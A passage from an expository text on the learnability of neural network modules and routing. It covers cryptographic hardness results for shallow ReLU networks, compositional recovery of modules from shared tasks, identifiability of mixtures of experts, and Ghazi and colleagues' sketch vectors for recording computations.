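Many learning algorithms work with averages instead of solving equations. The *statistical-query model* describes such algorithms. Instead of seeing examples, the learner names a bounded function of the input and output and gets back its average over the input distribution, with an error of up to some tolerance $\tau$. These queries differ from the ones discussed so far, in which the observer chooses an input. Noisy gradient descent, a version of the usual way to train neural networks, fits this model.

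Averages reveal almost nothing about a parity function, because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. A theorem from the 1990s shows that a statistical-query learner with tolerance $\tau$ needs on the order of $2^d\tau^2$ queries to tell a parity on $d$ bits from coin flips. With 100 bits and a tolerance of one in a million, that is about $10^{18}$ queries.

Such lower bounds also hold when the inputs are real numbers rather than bits, at least for networks with two hidden layers. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) proved in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* that a statistical-query learner needs either more than polynomially many queries or an unrealistically fine tolerance to learn these networks from Gaussian inputs. The proof doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

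Chen and colleagues build on a technique that Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi published in 2021. A Gaussian number is positive half the time, so the signs of $d$ independent Gaussian inputs are $d$ random bits. A network can convert its inputs to these bits and then compute a parity. But a ReLU network is continuous, so it can't jump from 0 to 1, and inputs very close to zero come out as fractions. Daniely and Vardi added a component that detects those inputs and forces the output to zero. Their version used three hidden layers, and Chen and colleagues reduced that to two.

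The result was surprising because Santosh Vempala and John Wilmes had shown in 2019 that no such lower bound can hold for a family of functions in which any two members differ on almost every input. Chen and colleagues avoided this limit by using networks whose outputs are often identical, for instance wherever the detector forces the output to zero.

They also concede that the parity version is not very convincing evidence of real difficulty. A large class of algorithms fails on parity networks, but a learner who sees individual examples can discard those with inputs near zero, take the signs of the rest and solve for the secret subset by Gaussian elimination.

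### Rounding away the equations

A function that no efficient learner can learn must block the elimination step too. *Learning with rounding*, a problem from cryptography, does this by discarding part of each answer. In a toy version, the secret is a list of whole numbers, say (3, 7). Given an input such as (2, 5), the function multiplies matching entries and adds the results, which gives $6 + 35 = 41$. It keeps only the last digit, 1, and reports only whether that digit lies between 3 and 7, which here it does not. An observer who saw the last digits could solve for the secret, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover it from the yes-or-no answers alone once the secret is long and the modulus (ten in this toy) is suitably large.

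A network with one hidden layer can compute such a function on whole-number inputs, because the function depends only on a weighted sum of the inputs. Converting from Gaussian inputs again brings the total to two hidden layers. Chen and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time learner for these networks would give an algorithm for learning with rounding that is only slightly slower than polynomial. The learner in the theorem may return any function, but its error must be very small and must shrink as the number of inputs grows.

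The strength of this result depends on the assumption that learning with rounding is hard. Cryptographers have based practical encryption proposals on that assumption, so it has had some scrutiny. The better-studied problem of *learning with errors*, which adds small random errors instead of rounding, has been proved as hard as the hardest cases of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For rounding with a modulus of moderate size, the corresponding proof worked only when the number of examples was limited in advance, a limit that a learner doesn't face.

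Qian (2026), in *Information Loss Is All You Need*, claims to remove that limit by using a different rounding rule. The claimed theorem covers networks with two hidden layers whose inputs are drawn uniformly from a finite grid. It rules out efficient learners, even on quantum computers, provided that the lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. Qian notes that exhaustive search could identify the secret from a number of examples proportional to its length, so the only obstacle would be computing time.

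This preprint deserves some caution because it is very new, has a single author, and contains more than a hundred pages of argument. One of its theorems has a computer-checked proof, but AI wrote all of the project-specific code. Qian checked that the main formal statement matched the paper's and that the code compiled without unproved gaps, but did not compare the steps of the formal proof with those of the written one.

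The case of one hidden layer is less settled when the inputs are Gaussian and the outputs are noiseless. Chen and colleagues knew of no algorithm that is polynomial in every parameter without extra assumptions about the weights, and of no proof that one is impossible. But if the inputs are uniformly random bits, networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn, assuming that the learning with rounding problem is hard. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness for Gaussian inputs when the outputs carry a little Gaussian noise, whose size shrinks only polynomially with the number of inputs.

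All these constructions use networks that grow with the number of inputs. Learning is much easier if the number of neurons stays fixed. An earlier algorithm by Chen, Klivans and Meka learns ReLU networks of any depth without biases from Gaussian examples. Its running time is polynomial in the number of inputs, but can grow extremely fast with the number of neurons.

### Functions that stay hard when the observer chooses the inputs

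An observer who can choose inputs can recover parity with 100 queries. Preventing such an observer from learning a network's function requires something stronger, a *pseudorandom function*. This is a family of functions indexed by a secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but no efficient observer without it can tell the function's outputs from coin flips, even after choosing the inputs.

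Leslie Valiant observed that pseudorandom functions, if they exist, are unlearnable. If a learner could predict such a function's output on a fresh input noticeably better than chance, one could tell the function from coin flips by checking the predictions, which the definition of a pseudorandom function rules out.

Pseudorandom functions also fit into shallow networks. According to the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), Moni Naor and Omer Reingold showed that five layers of majority gates can compute one if factoring certain products of two primes is hard. A majority gate outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1, and a few ReLU neurons can imitate it. Chen and colleagues start from a later four-layer construction that relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, a standard assumption related to discrete logarithms. They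 add two layers to handle Gaussian inputs and conclude that, under this assumption, no efficient observer with queries can learn every ReLU network with six hidden layers, even to within a small constant error. Quantum computers could break the Diffie–Hellman version. A second version assumes that learning with errors is hard, and no quantum attack of that kind is known for that problem. This version also needs only a constant number of layers, though Chen and colleagues don't say how many.

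It may seem odd that the search for creases fails here, given that the observer can query any real-valued input and not just bits. The reason is visible in the formula for the network. If $f$ is the pseudorandom function on bits, the network computes

$$F(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(f(\mathrm{sign}(z)) - B(z)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{sign}(z)$ turns each positive input into 1 and every other input into 0. The function $B$ is public. It is zero unless some input is close to zero, and it is at least 1 wherever the conversion to bits would leave a fraction.

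Anyone who knows $f(\mathrm{sign}(z))$ can therefore work out $F(z)$, so real-valued queries give no more information than queries on bits. The creases that depend on the key lie among the fractional values, where $B$ has already reduced the output to zero, so they exist in the weights but never show in the output. Rolnick and Kording's theorem excludes this case by assuming that every crease remains visible.

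Whether queries help thus depends on depth. The table assumes exact outputs, and its hardness entries depend on the cryptographic assumptions above.

| Hidden layers | From random examples | From queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open for Gaussian inputs; hard for uniformly random bits | Approximate recovery of any network; exact recovery of almost all |
| 2 | Hard for Gaussian inputs | Exact recovery under Daniely and Granot's conditions; worst case open |
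| 3 to 5 | Hard for Gaussian inputs | Recovery if all the relevant creases cross, with no general polynomial bound; worst case open |
| 6 or more | Hard for Gaussian inputs | Hard in the worst case |

Daniely and Granot use queries to recover most networks with two hidden layers exactly, if the first layer is narrow enough, but some of these networks are hard to learn from random examples. The open cases are unlikely to be settled soon. Chen and colleagues note that learnability with queries is tied to how shallow a circuit for a pseudorandom function can be, and whether three layers of threshold gates are enough is a long-standing problem.

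If the final output of a modular network depends on even one module that computes a pseudorandom function, no efficient observer can learn that module from the network's behaviour, however simple the other modules are. The same is true of a routing rule that nobody can predict.

### Where trained networks fall

The exact recovery results hold for shallow networks or for weights without coincidences. The lower bounds so far use weights designed around a secret, but two results suggest that networks with ordinary weights can also be hard to learn.

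Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, drew the weights of depth-two networks at random, for example from a normal or uniform distribution. They proved that no efficient algorithm can learn most of these networks if it has to work for every input distribution. The difficulty comes from the input distribution, which can be tailored to the particular weights, rather than from unusual weights.

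The second result keeps the inputs Gaussian. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023) proves that depth-three ReLU networks remain hard to learn from random examples even when their weight matrices are non-degenerate, which is one way to define generic weights, meaning weights with no special coincidences. The proof uses a learner to distinguish pseudorandom labels from truly random ones, since its error is small on the former and must be large on the latter. The networks in this proof still have a hard function at their core, but the theorem shows that generic weights are not enough to make learning from random examples easy. Daniely and Granot do recover generic networks, largely because they use queries.

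Realistic data don't necessarily make learning feasible either. Natural images are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrangements, and researchers commonly hypothesize that they lie near a *manifold*, a curved surface of much lower dimension. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) shows that networks with one hidden layer can still be cryptographically hard to learn when their inputs lie on a manifold.

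Each of these lower bounds lets an adversary choose the weights, the inputs or both, whereas training does not set weights adversarially. According to the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a related theorem on threshold networks shows that a sufficiently expressive family of networks can encode cryptographic problems if nothing is assumed about the data, but it does not show that practical networks are unlearnable.

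Arguably, ordinary training should not yield the hardest functions, because training is itself an efficient learning algorithm. If no efficient algorithm can learn to predict a function from random examples, training on such examples will not produce a network that predicts it. A network that computes a pseudorandom function must have got it some other way. Perhaps an engineer set the weights directly, or the training data included the intermediate steps.

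The argument applies only to inputs like those in the training data, because training leaves the network's function largely unconstrained on unusual inputs. It also concerns only prediction. An observer who repeated the training from a different random start might get a network with nearly the same answers, but this would not show that the two networks have the same modules.

The recovery theorems don't cover trained networks much better. "Almost all weights" means almost all points in the space of possible weights, but training doesn't pick points at random. It may produce nearly duplicate neurons, which make $\delta$ tiny, or neurons that never switch on for any input, which make no crease. Networks often have more first-layer neurons than inputs, which breaks one of Daniely and Granot's conditions for two hidden layers. Their guarantee for most weights also requires a second layer 3.5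 times as wide as the first, whereas many classifiers get narrower towards the output. Whether recovery works on trained networks therefore has to be tested, and Rolnick and Kording's tests on such networks reached no further than the second layer.

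## Fixed connections and connections that depend on the input

The chain $2u + 3$ always runs its modules in the same order, which is partly why its behaviour reveals so little about them. Suppose instead that the same two modules, $f(u) = 2u$ and $g(u) = u + 3$, sometimes run in the opposite order, and that the observer knows the order for each input. The network returns $2u + 3$ when $f$ runs first and $2(u + 3) = 2u + 6$ when $g$ runs first.

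Rival modules now have to fit both results. Let the observer assume that the modules are affine (straight-line functions), say $f(u) = au + b$ and $g(u) = cu + d$. The first order requires $ac = 2$ and $bc + d = 3$. The other order requires $ac = 2$ again and $ad + b = 6$. That makes three different equations for four unknowns, and the solutions are

$$f(u) = au + (3a - 6), \qquad g(u) = \frac{2}{a}\,u + \Big(\frac{12}{a} - 3\Big)$$

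for any nonzero $a$. One order alone left two numbers free, so seeing both orders has removed one of them. The true modules have $a = 2$. But $a = 1$ gives $u - 3$ and $2u + 9$, which also compute $2u + 3$ in one order and $2u + 6$ in the other. In that rival it is $g$ that doubles, so the observer still can't say which module does the doubling.

If the network also sends some inputs through $f$ alone, the observer sees $2u$ on this third route, so $a$ must be 2. A third route that applies $f$ twice would also determine $a$, because its output is $4u$ and $a = 2$ is the only member of the family that fits.

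Having the same module in several places helps here, and this can also happen in a fixed graph. If a network always runs $f$ twice and computes $4u$, the only affine modules that $f$ could be are $2u$ and $-2u$, provided the observer knows that both positions hold the same module. If a fixed graph uses each module only once, its routing rule is trivial, but its behaviour doesn't determine the graph or, by the invertible-map argument, the modules.

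### Tasks that share modules

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally*, proved a result of this kind for networks with many modules. They work with a *teacher*, which is the network with hidden modules, and a *student*, a second network that learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs. The student is in effect the observer's reconstruction. The teacher performs many tasks, and on each one it computes

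$$y = r^\top \psi(Wx), \qquad W = \sum_{m=1}^{M} z_m \Theta_m.$$

Each module $\Theta_m$ is a matrix of weights that turns the input $x$ into a list of numbers. The teacher adds these lists in the proportions $z_m$, applies the activation function $\psi$, and combines the results using weights $r$ that all tasks share. A module with $z_m = 0$ is not used in the task, so the list $z$ serves as the communication graph.

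The student never receives $z$, but its input-output pairs are grouped by task, and it can set its own proportions for each task. The observer therefore knows when the arrangement changes but not what it changes to, which is less than the observer of $f$ and $g$ knew.

Suppose the student fits the training tasks perfectly, with unlimited data covering every possible input. Schug and colleagues prove that it will then fit every other combination of the modules as well, under these conditions:

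- **Compositional support.** Every module appears in at least one training task.
- **Connected support.** The training tasks link all the modules together, so that no group of modules appears only in isolation from the rest.
- **Matching size.** The student has as many modules and hidden neurons as the teacher.

There are also technical conditions, such as having at least as many inputs as modules and no coincidences among the weights. Few tasks are needed. If each family of tasks mixes one pair of modules in varying proportions, three random tasks per family are almost surely enough. A chain of 99 pairs links 100 modules, so 297 tasks would cover every combination, including those that use all 100 modules at once.

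The training tasks must have connected support as well as include every module. In Schug and colleagues' example, the training tasks for six modules combine modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. The student trains on every module but still fails on a task that combines 1 and 6. It succeeds if the training also includes tasks that combine 3 and 4.

A smaller case, with one input and two ReLU neurons whose outputs the network adds, shows what goes wrong. Two modules both have the weights $(1, -1)$, and the training tasks use them only separately. Each module returns $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|$. A student that stores one of them as $(-1, 1)$ also returns $|x|$ on every training task. But when both modules are used together, the true weights add to $(2, -2)$ and the network returns $2|x|$, while the student's weights cancel to $(0, 0)$ and it returns 0.

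Even when all the conditions hold, the student recovers the teacher's modules only up to an invertible linear mixture. The student's first two modules could be $\Theta_1 + \Theta_2$ and $\Theta_1 - \Theta_2$, with the proportions in which it combines them adjusted to match. It can then predict every combination without having recovered the individual modules. The order of the hidden neurons and some signs can also differ, which is harmless.

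One could require the student to use no more modules per task than the teacher does. In the six-module chain, this would fix module 2 up to scale, because it is the only module that the pairs 1–2 and 2–3 share. It would not fix module 1, which appears only alongside module 2, so the student could mix any multiple of module 2 into it without using an extra module on any task.

Schug and colleagues then trained students on randomly generated teachers. Allowing for linear mixing, the students' modules matched the teachers' closely when the support was connected and noticeably less well when it wasn't. Students slightly larger than their teachers did best because they were easier to train. But when each task either included or excluded each module, recovery got worse once the student had more than eight times as many hidden neurons as the teacher, or more than twice as many modules. A student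 with enough modules can use a separate one for each task without learning what the tasks share, which is a problem for an observer who doesn't know how many modules the teacher has.

Other gaps remain between the theorem and practice. Schug and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent may not find the solution the theorem describes, and that the data required seemed to grow unfavourably with the number of modules. Their student networks also did worse on tasks that combined more modules than any training task had.

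### Predicting new combinations without matching modules

In those experiments, students built from combinable modules could handle new combinations, but ordinary networks adapted to new tasks in two standard ways could not. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), however, found in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that a student does not need modules of its own. They gave plain fully connected networks a description of each task as an extra input, and the networks generalised to new combinations once they were large enough and had trained on enough tasks. The number of training tasks required grew more slowly than the total number of combinations.

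Redhardt and colleagues show that connected support is still necessary to guarantee success, whatever the student's design, because without it different teachers can produce the same outputs on all the training tasks but different outputs on other tasks. In their experiments, performance also dropped when a few modules appeared only rarely in training.

So a student can predict new combinations correctly without being built like the teacher, and its success alone is little evidence of what its parts compute. Redhardt and colleagues did find a trace of the teacher's structure inside the successful students, whose hidden activity encoded which modules each task used. They trained a linear formula to predict these modules from the activity of the third hidden layer, and scored it on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When the task description was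 a handful of worked examples, the formula scored 0.90 on the hidden layer and −0.23 on the description itself, so the network had evidently inferred the combination from the examples.

That finding concerns the communication graph, not the functions of the modules, and it required access to the hidden layers. *Attention as a Hypernetwork* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, applies the idea to transformers. It describes attention as a system in which a short code specifies the operation between each pair of positions, and pieces of the code can be recombined.

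### A gate that chooses between experts

Now suppose that nobody tells the observer anything about the arrangement, but that the routing rule has a simple, known form. The best-studied case is a mixture of experts with a *softmax* gate. Makkuva, Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the gridlock in Mixture-of-Experts*, write the probability of an output $y$ given an input $x$ as

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{e^{w_i \cdot x}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot x}}\; \mathcal{N}\big(y \mid g(a_i \cdot x),\, \sigma^2\big).$$

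Expert $i$ takes a weighted sum $a_i \cdot x$ of the inputs and applies a fixed function $g$. The gate gives each expert a score $w_i \cdot x$ and turns the scores into probabilities. The network picks one expert according to those probabilities and returns that expert's output plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If two experts score 2 and 0, for example, the network picks the first 88% of the time.

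Adding 5 to both scores would leave that 88% unchanged, so adding the same vector to every $w_i$ has no effect on behaviour. Neither does renumbering the experts. Wenxin Jiang and Martin Tanner proved in 1999 that, under certain conditions, these are the only parameter changes that leave behaviour the same. An observer can remove both ambiguities by setting the last gate vector to zero and listing the experts in an agreed order.

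It may seem surprising that behaviour determines so much more here than it does in a chain of two modules. The reason is that each expert's output is also the network's output. There is no hidden interface at which one could insert a function and undo it later. (There are exceptions. If both experts in a mixture of two compute the same function, the gate has no effect and the observer can learn nothing about it.)

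Recovering the gate and experts also depends on what is known about their form. Scannell, Ek and Richards (2021), in *Identifiable Mixtures of Sparse Variational Gaussian Process Experts*, point out that different components with different mixing weights can generate the same observations. For example, if a network returns a weighted average of its experts' outputs, an output of 5 could be equal parts of 4 and 6, or one part of 2 to three parts of 6. Only assumptions about how the experts and the gate vary from input to input can rule out such alternatives.

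### Learning the experts before the gate

Even if the experts and gate are identifiable, the observer still needs a method to recover them. The traditional method is *expectation-maximisation* (EM), which alternates between estimating which expert produced each output and refitting the experts and gate to match. Makkuva and colleagues confirmed in experiments that EM often gets stuck on wrong answers. Recovery is difficult because the observer starts out knowing neither the gate nor the experts. Knowing the gate would usually let them tell which expert had produced each output and then fit the experts by regression, while knowing the experts would let them work out the gate by classification.

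Makkuva and colleagues break the circle by finding a statistic of the data that depends on the experts' weights but in which the gate's weights cancel. Their inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution. For linear experts, with $g(u) = u$, the calculation goes like this:

1. Replace each output $y$ by $y^3 - 3(1 + \sigma^2)y$. If the expert computed $u = a_i \cdot x$, this equals $u^3 - 3u$ once the noise averages out.
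2. Correlate the result with products of three inputs, after a standard correction. For Gaussian inputs, a theorem called Stein's lemma turns this correlation into an average of third derivatives, taken of the gate's probability times $u^3 - 3u$.
3. By the product rule, those derivatives contain terms in which the gate's probability is differentiated and terms in which it isn't. The unwanted ones are multiplied by $u^3 - 3u$, by its first derivative $3u^2 - 3$ or by its second derivative $6u$. All three average to zero when $u$ is a standard Gaussian number.
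4. The third derivative is 6, so what survives is a sum with one term per expert, each built only from $a_i$. A standard decomposition then extracts the separate vectors.

The averages in the third step vanish if each $a_i$ has length one and is perpendicular to all the gate's vectors. The gate's choice is then independent of the number that the expert computes. This is restrictive, since one might expect a useful gate to use some of the same features as its experts.

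After recovering the experts, Makkuva and colleagues run EM on the gate alone and prove that it converges to the true gate from random starting points. The method requires Gaussian inputs, a known function $g$, a known noise level and more than $2k - 1$ input dimensions for $k$ experts, so ten experts require at least 20 dimensions. Under these conditions, an observer can learn both the modules and the hidden routing rule from random input-output pairs. But an expert layer inside a large network receives inputs far from Gaussian, and its experts are themselves small networks.

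More recent theory concerns how quickly the estimates improve as data accumulate. In *Dendrograms of Mixing Measures for Softmax-Gated Gaussian Mixture of Experts*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues identify the interaction between gate and experts as one of the main obstacles. The interaction is visible in a single term of the mixture with one input, $e^{wx}(ax + b)$. Differentiating this term by the expert's slope $a$ gives $x e^{wx}$, and so does differentiating it once by the gate's $w$ and once by the expert's intercept $b$. A small error in the slope can therefore look like a pair of matched errors in the gate and the intercept, especially when the observer fits more experts than the network has and two of them together fit one true expert. Do and colleagues establish finite-sample convergence despite this, and also address how to choose the number of experts.

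When the network returns a weighted average of its experts' outputs, least-squares estimates converge much faster for experts built from sigmoid or tanh neurons than for polynomial experts, including linear ones. A gate that activates only the top-scoring expert avoids most of the interaction, because its exact scores affect the output only where the top choice changes.

In easy cases, training can find both the modules and the rule for choosing between them. Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Modular Networks*, drew points from two Gaussian clusters, then rotated the points from one cluster and stretched those from the other. They trained a network with two linear modules and a gate to map the original points to the transformed ones, without labels showing which cluster each point came from. The error fell to nearly zero. One module learned the rotation, the other learned the stretching,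 and the gate sent each point to the correct module.

### When nobody can predict the route

The gate in a mixture of experts is learnable partly because its form is so simple. To see what remains when the rule is arbitrary, consider a network that returned these outputs:

| Input | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 8 | 12 | 5 | 8 | 10 |

The observer knows only that the network has two affine modules and sends each input to one of them. Two lines must cover all six points, so at least one line must pass through three or more. The only sets of three points on a line are the first three, which lie on $y = 2x$, and the last three, which lie on $y = x + 3$. The six examples therefore determine both modules exactly, even though nobody told the observer which module handled which input.

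The observer can also work out the communication graph for each of these inputs by checking which line the point is on. This fails only at $x = 3$, where the lines meet and both modules return 6. With noisy outputs, it would also fail for inputs near 3.

An observer who has recovered both modules perfectly may still be unable to predict the network's next output. On the input 10, the network will return either 20 or 13. If a pseudorandom function with a secret key picks the module, no efficient observer can do noticeably better than guess, no matter how many other outputs that observer has seen. Querying the input 10 reveals which module the network used, but this doesn't help predict the output on 11.

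Separating the modules from the rule is useful because the modules may still be recoverable when the rule is unlearnable. The theorem of Ghazi and colleagues relies on the same separation, though it applies to learning from traces, not from behaviour alone.

The example depends heavily on the assumption that the modules are straight lines. If the modules could be as complicated as the rule, behaviour couldn't determine which part of the computation belongs to the modules and which to the rule. A single module could return $2x$ on some inputs and $x + 3$ on others, with a rule that always picks that module. Or the two modules could swap functions on every input above 5, with the rule swapping its choices to match. Neither change would alter the network's behaviour. The example also depends on each module's result being visible at the output. If another unknown module followed the two lines,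 the observer would face the same ambiguities as in a chain.

### Routing inside and outside the network

How bad the worst case can be depends on whether the rule runs inside or outside the network. A rule that runs outside it, like the parser of a neural module network, can be any rule. A person could choose the layout for each question by hand, or use information that never reaches the network. If the choice depends on such information, the same input can produce different outputs on different days. An observer who queries the network could notice this but not explain it.

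When a trained network computes its own routing, its weights limit the size of the routing rule. Suppose the gate has a million 16-bit weights. It can then implement at most $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ different rules. A standard bound from learning theory on the number of examples needed depends only on the logarithm of this number. Given about 1.1 billion random inputs with known routes, any gate of this design that reproduces all the routes will, with very high probability, be right on at least 99% of further inputs from the same distribution.

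The fundamental obstacle to recovering a rule inside the network is therefore finding a gate that fits, not a lack of data. Small networks can compute pseudorandom functions, so finding the gate may be infeasible even when a billion examples would single it out. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a pseudorandom gate, for the reason given earlier, but it might still produce one that an observer can't learn. Training adjusts a gate using signals from inside the network, which an observer limited to behaviour doesn't have.

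An internal gate has its own inputs and outputs, so it also counts as a module. If it reads the output of an earlier module, as gates in deep networks do, an observer of behaviour can't separate the two, because a change of coordinates between them leaves every route the same.

### What modular networks gain

One reason to look for a modular reconstruction is that it can need far less data. Suppose we need ten values along each input to describe a function to the required accuracy. A general function of ten inputs then has $10^{10}$ values to learn, while a sum of five functions of two inputs each has only $5 \times 10^2 = 500$.

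Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, make this precise for tasks of the form

$$y(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j(U_j^\top x),$$

where $U_j$ reduces the full input to the few numbers that module $j$ needs. In their theory, a monolithic network (one without separate modules) needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the input's dimension $m$. For a modular network of matching form, the number doesn't depend on $m$ at all. The theory treats a network's output as a linear function of its weights, which real networks don't satisfy. For monolithic networks, experiments on sums of sine waves followed the predicted trends, though with larger errors than predicted when data were scarce.

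This saving depends on each module receiving the right inputs, and Boopathy and colleagues note that a modular architecture alone often doesn't ensure that. They developed a training rule to align the network's modules with those of the task, and report that it found the true modules in their tests. Even a perfect fit doesn't determine each $y_j$ uniquely, because adding a constant to one and subtracting it from another leaves the fit unchanged.

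How far ordinary training falls short was the subject of an earlier study. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, generated data from known rules. In the simplest version, each example has two numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ and a label $c$, and the answer is $\alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2$. The label appears in the input, so the ideal solution is easy to state: give each value of $c$ its own module. They compared four designs, including versions with attention and recurrent networks, and counted how often each came out best:

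| Design | Best in |
|---|---|
| Correct routing built in | 61.4% of experiments |
| Learned gate that sees only $c$ | 20.5% |
| One monolithic network | 10.8% |
| Learned gate that sees everything | 7.3% |

The network whose gate receives the whole input beat the monolithic one in 59.6% of experiments, so modularity helped a little, but it did far worse than the design with correct routing. Some networks showed *collapse*. In one with four modules and four rules to learn, one module never became active and another handled two rules. A shortage of data can't explain this, because every training step used new examples.

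The percentages come from small networks and predate four years of work on training mixtures of experts, so they may not describe current networks. But they illustrate a problem for any observer who fits a modular network to another network's behaviour. The fit can be good even if the fitted modules divide the work differently from the true ones.

Kirsch and colleagues avoided collapse by training the modules and gate for many steps between changes of assignment. This was enough for the rotating and stretching task. On a standard image-classification dataset, however, their modular network was more accurate on the training images but no better on new ones. They found that the gate had overfitted to specific features of the training data.

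Building more structure into the routing can help. In *Block-Operations*, Dietz and Klakow (2024) designed a network that divides its activity into blocks, can pass a block on unchanged, and learns to route blocks according to the input. In one test, a network receives two pairs of digits and must give the last digit of the sum of one pair. Training covers all combinations for the first pair, but the second pair always combines a digit from 0 to 4 with one from 5 to 9. An ordinary network scored 0% on the missing combinations, which is worse than guessing. The block network sometimes got them all right, which suggests that it had learned to reuse one adding module for both pairs, even though two separate adders would have fitted the training data just as well.

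The table lists the four routing cases against the three targets. The observer has only the network's behaviour, except in the second row, where the observer is also told the arrangement.

| Case | Module functions | Communication graph | Routing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed graph | Not determined in general; reuse of a module can narrow the choice | Not determined | Trivial if the observer knows that the graph is fixed |
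| Changing graph, known arrangement | Up to changes that fit every observed arrangement; sometimes exact | Given | Known on past inputs; for new ones, depends on how simple the rule is |
| Hidden simple rule (softmax mixture of experts) | Identifiable up to order under Jiang and Tanner's conditions; learnable under those of Makkuva and colleagues | Probabilities before the output; often the actual choice after it | Identifiable up to a common shift; learnable under the same conditions |
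| Arbitrary rule | Recoverable if the modules are simple and their results visible | After the output, where the modules disagree | Not learnable in the worst case |

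## Adding a compact record of each computation

A developer who can see inside a network can record which module ran on a given input, instead of inferring it from the network's outputs. For example, the developer can record that the cat module ran, that it returned (0.6, 0.8), and which ten edges fed it. For the chain that computes $2u + 3$, such a log would show whether 10 or 12 passed between the modules when the input was 5.

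Ghazi and colleagues compress this log into a sketch, a single vector of fixed length $d$, which the extended network returns along with its ordinary output. They were interested in memory. A person who looks into the same room every day for a year can later estimate how often a cat was there. A network that only detects whether a cat is present can't do this unless it stores something from each run, and storing every intermediate value takes a lot of space. Sketches offer a way to answer such questions later, including questions nobody thought of when training the network.

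### One random matrix per module

Suppose first that every object feeds straight into the output module, and that each module produces at most one object. Pad every attribute vector with zeros until it has length $d$. Then give each module $M$ its own random $d \times d$ matrix $R_M$, drawn once and reused on every input. The sketch is

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, R_{M(\theta_i)}\, x_{\theta_i}.$$

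Here $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ are the objects, $M(\theta_i)$ is the module that produced $\theta_i$, $x_{\theta_i}$ is the object's attribute vector, and $w_i$ is its importance weight. For now the matrices are orthonormal, so they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths, and the transpose $R^T$ undoes $R$.

To recover the cat's vector $x_{\text{cat}}$, we multiply the sketch by $R_{\text{cat}}^T$, which undoes the cat's own matrix, and divide by the cat's weight. The other objects went through different matrices, which $R_{\text{cat}}^T$ does not undo, so their vectors end up pointing in random directions and add noise to the result.

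Two dimensions are far too few for this to work, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. Let the cat's vector be (0.6, 0.8) and its matrix the identity, which changes nothing. Let a chair have the vector (1, 0) and a matrix that turns vectors by 90 degrees, which gives (0, 1). If both weights are one half, the sketch is

$$s = \tfrac12 (0.6,\, 0.8) + \tfrac12 (0,\, 1) = (0.3,\, 0.9).$$

Multiplying by the identity and dividing by one half gives (0.6, 1.8). The first coordinate is correct, but the second is off by 1.0 because the chair's vector contributed only to that coordinate.

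With more dimensions, each entry receives less interference. The squares of a unit vector's entries add up to 1, so after a random rotation each entry has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. This is about 0.7 in two dimensions but only 0.01 in 10,000, where the cat's 0.8 might be recovered as 0.79 or 0.81. Some of the 10,000 errors will be larger than typical, with the largest around 0.04. Ghazi and colleagues' bounds cover every entry at once, so they include a logarithmic factor to account for these larger errors.

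Interference also depends on the importance weights. With ten objects of weight 0.1 each, the other nine each interfere with the cat by about 0.01 per entry. These contributions are independent and partly cancel, so the total is typically about 0.03. The general bound does not account for cancellation and grows as $1/(w\sqrt{d})$, which is 0.1 here, before constants and logarithms.

### Counting cats and telling them apart

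If the room contains two cats, both go through the same matrix. If their weights are equal, reading the sketch as before gives the sum of their vectors. This sum doesn't directly show how many cats there were, because its length also depends on how similar they are.

The second version of the sketch therefore gives each module two matrices, $R_{M,1}$ and $R_{M,2}$. The second one carries the constant vector $e_1 = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$, which is the same for every object:

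$$s_{\text{attr}}(\theta) = \tfrac12 R_{M(\theta),1}\, x_\theta + \tfrac12 R_{M(\theta),2}\, e_1.$$

Each cat now adds one copy of $R_{\text{cat},2}\, e_1$, whatever it looks like. Suppose there are three cats, each with weight 0.1. Multiplying the sketch by $R_{\text{cat},2}^T$ gives a vector whose first entry is about $3 \times 0.1 \times \tfrac12 = 0.15$. A single cat contributes 0.05, so dividing by 0.05 gives the number of cats, 3. Dividing the summed attributes by this number gives the cats' average attributes.

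That still leaves the problem of reading one particular cat. One could give each position in the list of inputs its own random matrix $R_i$ and apply it to whatever sits in that position. But then the two cats would have different matrices on top of $R_{\text{cat},1}$, and multiplying by $R_{\text{cat},1}^T$ would no longer give their sum. Ghazi and colleagues get both by using

$$\frac{I + R_i}{2},$$

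where $I$ is the identity matrix. They call this the *transparent* version of $R_i$. Applied to a vector $v$, it gives $\tfrac12 v + \tfrac12 R_i v$, which is one copy without the position's mark and one copy with it. Multiplying by $R_{\text{cat},1}^T$ picks up the unmarked copies of all the cats, while multiplying first by $R_i^T$ and then by $R_{\text{cat},1}^T$ picks up only the cat in position $i$. Each copy has half the strength of the original, so interference is a bigger problem than before.

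### Sketches inside sketches

The last step lets objects feed into other objects. The full mechanism has five formulas, each returning a vector of length $d$.

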